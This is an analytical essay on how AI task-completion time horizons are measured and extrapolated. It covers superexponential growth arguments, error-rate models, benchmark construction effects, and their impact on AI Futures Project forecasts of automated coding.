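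An AI system that could complete any task an expert can, however long, at least half the time would have an infinite 50% horizon. An exponential trend never reaches infinity, so if somebody builds such a system, horizons must have grown faster than exponentially at some point before then. Kwa and colleagues give this argument one paragraph and don't base a forecast on it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, relies on it more heavily and has suggested that each doubling of the horizon might take about 10% less time than the one before.

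Steady shortening of this kind leads to an infinite horizon by a definite date. If the next doubling takes T months, and each later one takes a fraction d of the time of its predecessor, infinitely many doublings take

T + Td + Td² + … = T / (1 − d)

If the first doubling takes seven months (T) and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before (d = 0.9), the total is 70 months. With a 20% reduction the total is 35 months, and with a 1% reduction it is 58 years. The argument doesn't favor any of these figures, because it requires only that growth speeds up at some point before the system exists. Growth could stay exponential until the final year and then jump, so even if the argument is right, an extended suite might show an ordinary exponential trend for many more doublings.

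Whether the horizon is infinite also depends on how evaluators define it. The human-relative horizon is the task length up to which a system does at least as well as people, so it is infinite for a system that beats people at every length. Under METR's 50% threshold, a system that matched METR's baseliners exactly, including their failures, would have a horizon of only 98 minutes.

More motivated people would do better, but they would still fail more often as tasks got harder. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's last theorem, which other mathematicians had failed to prove for more than three centuries. Evaluators who average only the successes would count this as a seven-year task. An AI system that solved half of all such problems would probably surpass every living mathematician, yet its 50% horizon could be seven years. The system in the argument therefore has to succeed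 half the time even on tasks that almost every expert fails.

The time one person can spend on a task also has a limit. A person who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years works 80,000 hours, and nobody can finish a longer task alone. Going from a 16-hour horizon to an 80,000-hour one takes 12.3 doublings, so an ordinary exponential trend would reach this limit in about five years at 143 days per doubling, or seven years at 207. Longer horizons describe a hypothetical person who works for more than a full career.

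Finally, the argument depends on the assumption that somebody will build the system in a finite time. A sceptic can accept every other step and conclude that the trend will stay exponential and nobody will ever build the system. The argument also gives no reason to expect earlier milestones sooner. If a forecaster thinks that a one-month horizon would be enough to transform the software industry, learning that full human ability requires an infinite horizon shouldn't make them expect the one-month horizon any earlier.

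### Whether each doubling adds less difficulty

A better argument for faster growth is based on the skills that long tasks require. Kokotajlo asks people to imagine a system that can reliably do anything that takes a professional ten years but can't do tasks that take 160 years. It is hard to name a skill that the system would still lack, or to explain why acquiring it would take four more doublings at the usual pace.

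In *Beyond The Last Horizon*, AI Futures Project observes that people's ability depends little on the length of the work. Programmers who can write short programs can also write long ones. People manage long projects by splitting them into stages, remembering what they have done and changing the plan when something fails. Mark Zuckerberg built Facebook over twenty years by programming a website, raising money and hiring staff, none of which required a skill specific to twenty-year projects. The group therefore expects an AI system to need more new skills to go from one-second tasks to one-day tasks than from one-year tasks to 100,000-year tasks, although each step is between 16 and 17 doublings of task length.

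The group also argues that current systems struggle with long tasks because developers train them mostly on short ones, which cost little to run and are easy to grade. No company can have a model practise a long task such as leading a political campaign a billion times. If the weakness comes from a lack of practice in planning and memory, developers might fix it for tasks of all lengths at once.

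The main objection is that success on short tasks predicts success on long ones less well for AI systems than for people. An employer can give someone a week's trial and then hire them for years, because a person who does well in the trial usually has the other skills the job requires. AI systems can already pass many such trials without being able to do the jobs. They also do very well on short intelligence tests, but their scores are a poor guide to how useful they are at work. A system that completes week-long tasks might therefore still lack something that a year-long project requires.

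METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, so they resemble trials more than jobs. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, once gave a 20% chance that a superhuman programmer would need a horizon of more than 1,200 years on these tasks. He was unsure how well they represented real work, and thought a system might need a very long measured horizon to handle real projects of a few months.

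The existing data don't settle the matter. Difficulty barely rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes and then rises faster again, so successive doublings in length have not become steadily easier so far. An extended suite could test more directly whether planning and memory skills carry over to tasks of any length. If they do, a system's success on 10-hour tasks should predict its success on 100-hour tasks.

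### Errors that accumulate

A longer task also gives a system more chances to make a mistake. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that each AI system has a roughly constant chance of a fatal error per minute of human time. Its probability of success on a task with human time t is then

p = exp(−rt)

where r is the rate of fatal errors. If r is 0.05 per hour, the 50% horizon is ln 2 / 0.05, or 13.9 hours, the 80% horizon is 4.5 hours, and the 99% horizon is 12 minutes. Doubling a task's length squares the probability of success. A system with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's, so being able to do a one-day task doesn't mean being able to do a two-day one.

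If the error rate r is constant, every horizon is finite as long as r is above zero. Because r includes only errors that the system doesn't repair, an infinite horizon would require it to repair every potentially fatal error. Suppose it makes one such error an hour and repairs 95% of them, so r is 0.05. If it learns to repair 97.5%, r halves and every horizon doubles. If it repairs 99.5%, the 50% horizon grows to 139 hours. On this view, the exponential trend means that developers have been halving the rate of fatal errors at regular intervals. This would also explain why the 80% horizons measured by Kwa and colleagues doubled every 204 days, almost the same as the 207 days for 50% horizons.

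The model doesn't fit perfectly. It puts the 80% horizon at 32% of the 50% horizon, while the measured share is between 17% and 25%, so success falls more gradually with length than the model predicts. In early 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, changed his mind and adopted the Weibull curve,

p = exp(−(t/s)^k)

where s sets the scale of length and k determines how the risk changes. When k is 1, the risk is constant, and when k is below 1, it falls as a task goes on. Ord cites estimates of about 0.6 for AI systems and 0.37 for people. With a 50% horizon of 13.9 hours, success on a task four times as long would be 6% at constant risk, 20% with a k of 0.6, and 31% with a k of 0.37. Falling risk helps the case for long horizons, because each extra hour adds less risk than the last. But success still approaches zero as tasks get longer, so the horizon stays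 finite.

A mixture of tasks can produce the same gradual decline even if the risk of error never falls during any of them. Suppose the error rate is 0.2 per hour for half the tasks and 0.01 for the other half. Average success is 52% on 10-hour tasks and 42% on 20-hour tasks. A single constant rate that gave 52% at 10 hours would give only 27% at 20, so an analyst could wrongly conclude that the system makes fewer errors later in a task. Zhao proves that a success curve of METR's form can occur even if the risk rises during each task.

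Repeated runs provide a better test. With a constant error rate, succeeding twice on the same task is as likely as succeeding once on a task twice as long, because exp(−rt) squared is exp(−2rt). This also holds for a mixture of easy and hard tasks, as long as the mixture is the same at every length. In METR's data, leading systems were typically as likely to succeed twice on the same task as to succeed once on a task only 1.3 to 1.4 times as long. Doubling a task's length therefore lowered their chance of success more than requiring a second success did. If Zhao's unverified assumptions hold, this suggests that risk grows faster than the time a task takes humans.

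If the result is right, it may be because errors compound as a task goes on, or because the longer tasks in the suite are harder minute for minute. Zhao suggests testing the same task at several lengths. Evaluators could have systems attempt the first 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours of one project, which would measure the effect of length while keeping the kind of work the same.

### Tasks that need a new idea

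A task can also be short and extremely hard. Some proofs would take half an hour to write down if anyone knew the central idea, but a thousand hours of careful work won't produce them without it. A system that makes 0.05 fatal errors an hour has a 97.5% chance of completing a half-hour task if length is the only obstacle, but its chance of producing such a proof could be close to zero.

We can add this obstacle to the model by writing

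p = q × exp(−rt)

where q is the chance that the system finds every idea a task needs. The 50% horizon becomes ln(2q)/r. With r at 0.05, it is 13.9 hours if q is 1 and 9.4 hours if q is 0.8. When q is below 0.5, the system fails more often than it succeeds at every length, even if it never makes a careless error. Better error checking lowers r but leaves q unchanged.

This helps explain why informed people expect different trends. People who think systems fail long tasks because errors accumulate will expect horizons to grow as the error rate falls, but have no reason to expect them to become infinite. Those who think systems lack certain abilities will expect a sudden jump when developers supply them, because one new ability could raise q on short and long tasks alike. METR's one-second and eight-hour tasks differ in both the number of steps and the thinking they require, so the time horizon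 reflects both obstacles.

The Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, was long an obvious example of a problem that needed an idea nobody had. In November 2026, TheZvi's newsletter *AI #196* reported that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved it, and that Anthropic had then used Claude to shorten the proof in Lean from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Both versions prove the same theorem, though one is almost 230 times as long as the other, so the size of a finished piece of work is a poor measure of how hard it was to find.

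By contrast, large software projects are often long but need few new ideas. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt predicts that by the end of 2026, AI systems will have 50% horizons of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need little original thought, but 90% horizons of only hours or days. With a constant error rate, the 90% horizon is 15% of the 50% horizon, so a system with a 50% horizon of 2,000 hours would have a 90% horizon of about 300 hours. The much wider gap that Greenblatt predicts would make sense if some very long tasks contain almost nothing difficult for AI systems, while some short ones contain a step that the systems can't do.

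### Why test builders write long tasks

Test builders can make a task longer by adding more of the same work, such as by asking for a video game with 40 levels instead of 10. They know the work is possible, can reuse most of the scoring program, and can estimate the human time by adding up the parts. Making a task harder requires a problem they can't easily solve themselves, some evidence that it has a solution, and a way to recognise the solution. Builders who have to supply fifty 1,000-hour tasks will therefore tend to fill the hours with more of the same work rather than with harder problems.

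The scoring determines how much difficulty the extra length adds. Suppose an AI system gets each level of the game right 98% of the time, independently of the others. If every level has to work, it passes the ten-level task 82% of the time and the 40-level task 45% of the time. If only 80% of the levels have to work, it passes both almost every time. Under the 80% rule, a system that can do the small task can already do the large one, so its measured horizon may jump from hours to weeks without any improvement in its ability.

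Filling the top of a suite with open research problems could have the opposite effect. An expert might rate one problem at 500 hours and another at 1,000, even though the second needs a far rarer insight. Each doubling of estimated time would then add more difficulty than the last, and the trend would slow. Evaluators can reduce both effects by treating large routine projects and research problems as separate strata with fixed shares. They should also test a small version of each large project to learn how much difficulty its size adds.

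### A bend in the conversion function

The effect on the trend is easiest to see when ability grows at a constant rate. Suppose the best system's ability rises by one unit a year, and each doubling of human time adds one unit of difficulty up to 16 hours. The horizon then doubles every year until it reaches 16 hours. Its growth after that depends on how much difficulty each further doubling adds:

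| Year | Ability | Horizon if each doubling adds half a unit | Horizon if it adds one unit | Horizon if it adds two units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 2 | 2 | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 3 | 3 | 64 hours | 32 hours | 23 hours |
| 4 | 4 | 256 hours | 64 hours | 32 hours |
| 6 | 6 | 4,096 hours | 256 hours | 64 hours |

The doubling time equals the difficulty added per doubling divided by the ability gained per year. If each doubling adds half a unit of difficulty, the doubling time falls from one year to six months. If each adds two units, it rises to two years. By year 6, the horizon is about two working years in the first case and eight working days in the second, although ability grows at the same rate throughout.

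A bend in the conversion function can look exactly like a change in the speed of progress. If each doubling always added one unit, but ability started rising by two units a year after year 2, the horizon would also be 64 hours in year 3 and 256 in year 4. Evaluators can distinguish the two cases by measuring how much the system improves on tasks it used to pass half the time. Under the Rasch model, success on a 16-hour task rises from 50% in year 2 to 73% in year 3 if ability grows as before, and to 88% if it grows twice as fast. Evaluators have to make this comparison soon after year 2, because by year 6 the system passes at least 98% of these tasks in both cases.

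An infinite horizon requires a ceiling on difficulty as tasks get longer. For example, if successive doublings of task length beyond 16 hours added a half, a quarter and an eighth of a unit of difficulty, and so on, together they would add only one unit. A year after reaching a 16-hour horizon, the best system would then succeed at least half the time on tasks of any length. A constant chance of fatal error rules out such a ceiling, because the probability of success keeps falling towards zero as tasks get longer.

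### What this does to forecasts

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses these ideas to predict when AI will automate programming. Its main milestone before superintelligence is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The original version of the model extrapolated METR's time horizons to a length that seemed sufficient for an automated coder. It related horizons to effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in how efficiently developers use it.

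The model has a parameter called the doubling difficulty growth factor, which multiplies the progress in effective compute required for each successive doubling of the horizon. At 1, every doubling requires the same progress. Below 1, each doubling requires less than the one before, and the horizon becomes infinite after a finite amount of progress. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa reports that changing this parameter alone could move the predicted date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. He doubts that anyone can determine its value from time horizons, which he considers too poorly defined.

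A simplified calculation shows why the dates are so sensitive. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's forecasters put the current doubling time at 4 and 4.5 months. Suppose the horizon is 16 hours, the next doubling takes four months, and effective compute keeps growing at its present rate:

| Growth factor | Time to a horizon of about one working year | Time to about 130 working years | Time to an infinite horizon |
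|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 22 months | 34 months | 50 months |
| 1 | 28 months | 56 months | Never |
| 1.08 | 36 months | 97 months | Never |

The three values give fairly similar dates for a horizon of one working year, but very different dates for longer horizons. Forecasters who think an automated coder needs a horizon of decades therefore have to know the growth factor much more precisely than those who think a year is enough.

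An extended suite would have to reach far beyond 16 hours to show whether the doubling time is changing. The next three doublings, up to 128 hours, would take about 11 months if each took 0.92 times as long as the one before, 12 months if the doubling time stayed constant, and 13 months if each took 1.08 times as long. Horizon estimates are typically off by a factor of two, which corresponds to four months of progress here, so these differences would be too small to detect. After six doublings, at 1,024 hours, the times would be about 20, 24 and 29 months, and evaluators might begin to tell the three cases apart. Even then, they would need to know that the new tasks had not changed the shape of the conversion function.

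In August 2026, the AI Futures Project changed its model partly to avoid this problem. It named two serious weaknesses of forecasting from time horizons. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and different assumptions about faster-than-exponential growth can lead to vastly different dates. The latest version keeps this method as an option and adds two others, based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up their programmers. The forecasters give the programming speed-up the most weight. They expect growth in the speed-up to accelerate somewhat too, but think this matters much less than it does for time horizons.

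All three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder. This is some reassurance, but the same people chose the inputs for each method, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Kwa's own model, which doesn't use time horizons and assumes no faster-than-exponential growth in capability, still predicts that 99% of AI research and development will be automated in 2032.

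The AI Futures Project also gives a simple version of the speed-up method. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that AI currently makes programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain would then grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Kokotajlo considers 1.04 times roughly the lowest plausible current speed-up. Using it instead of 2 would delay the automated coder by about two years, whereas Kwa's earliest and latest dates for the growth factor are 21 years apart.
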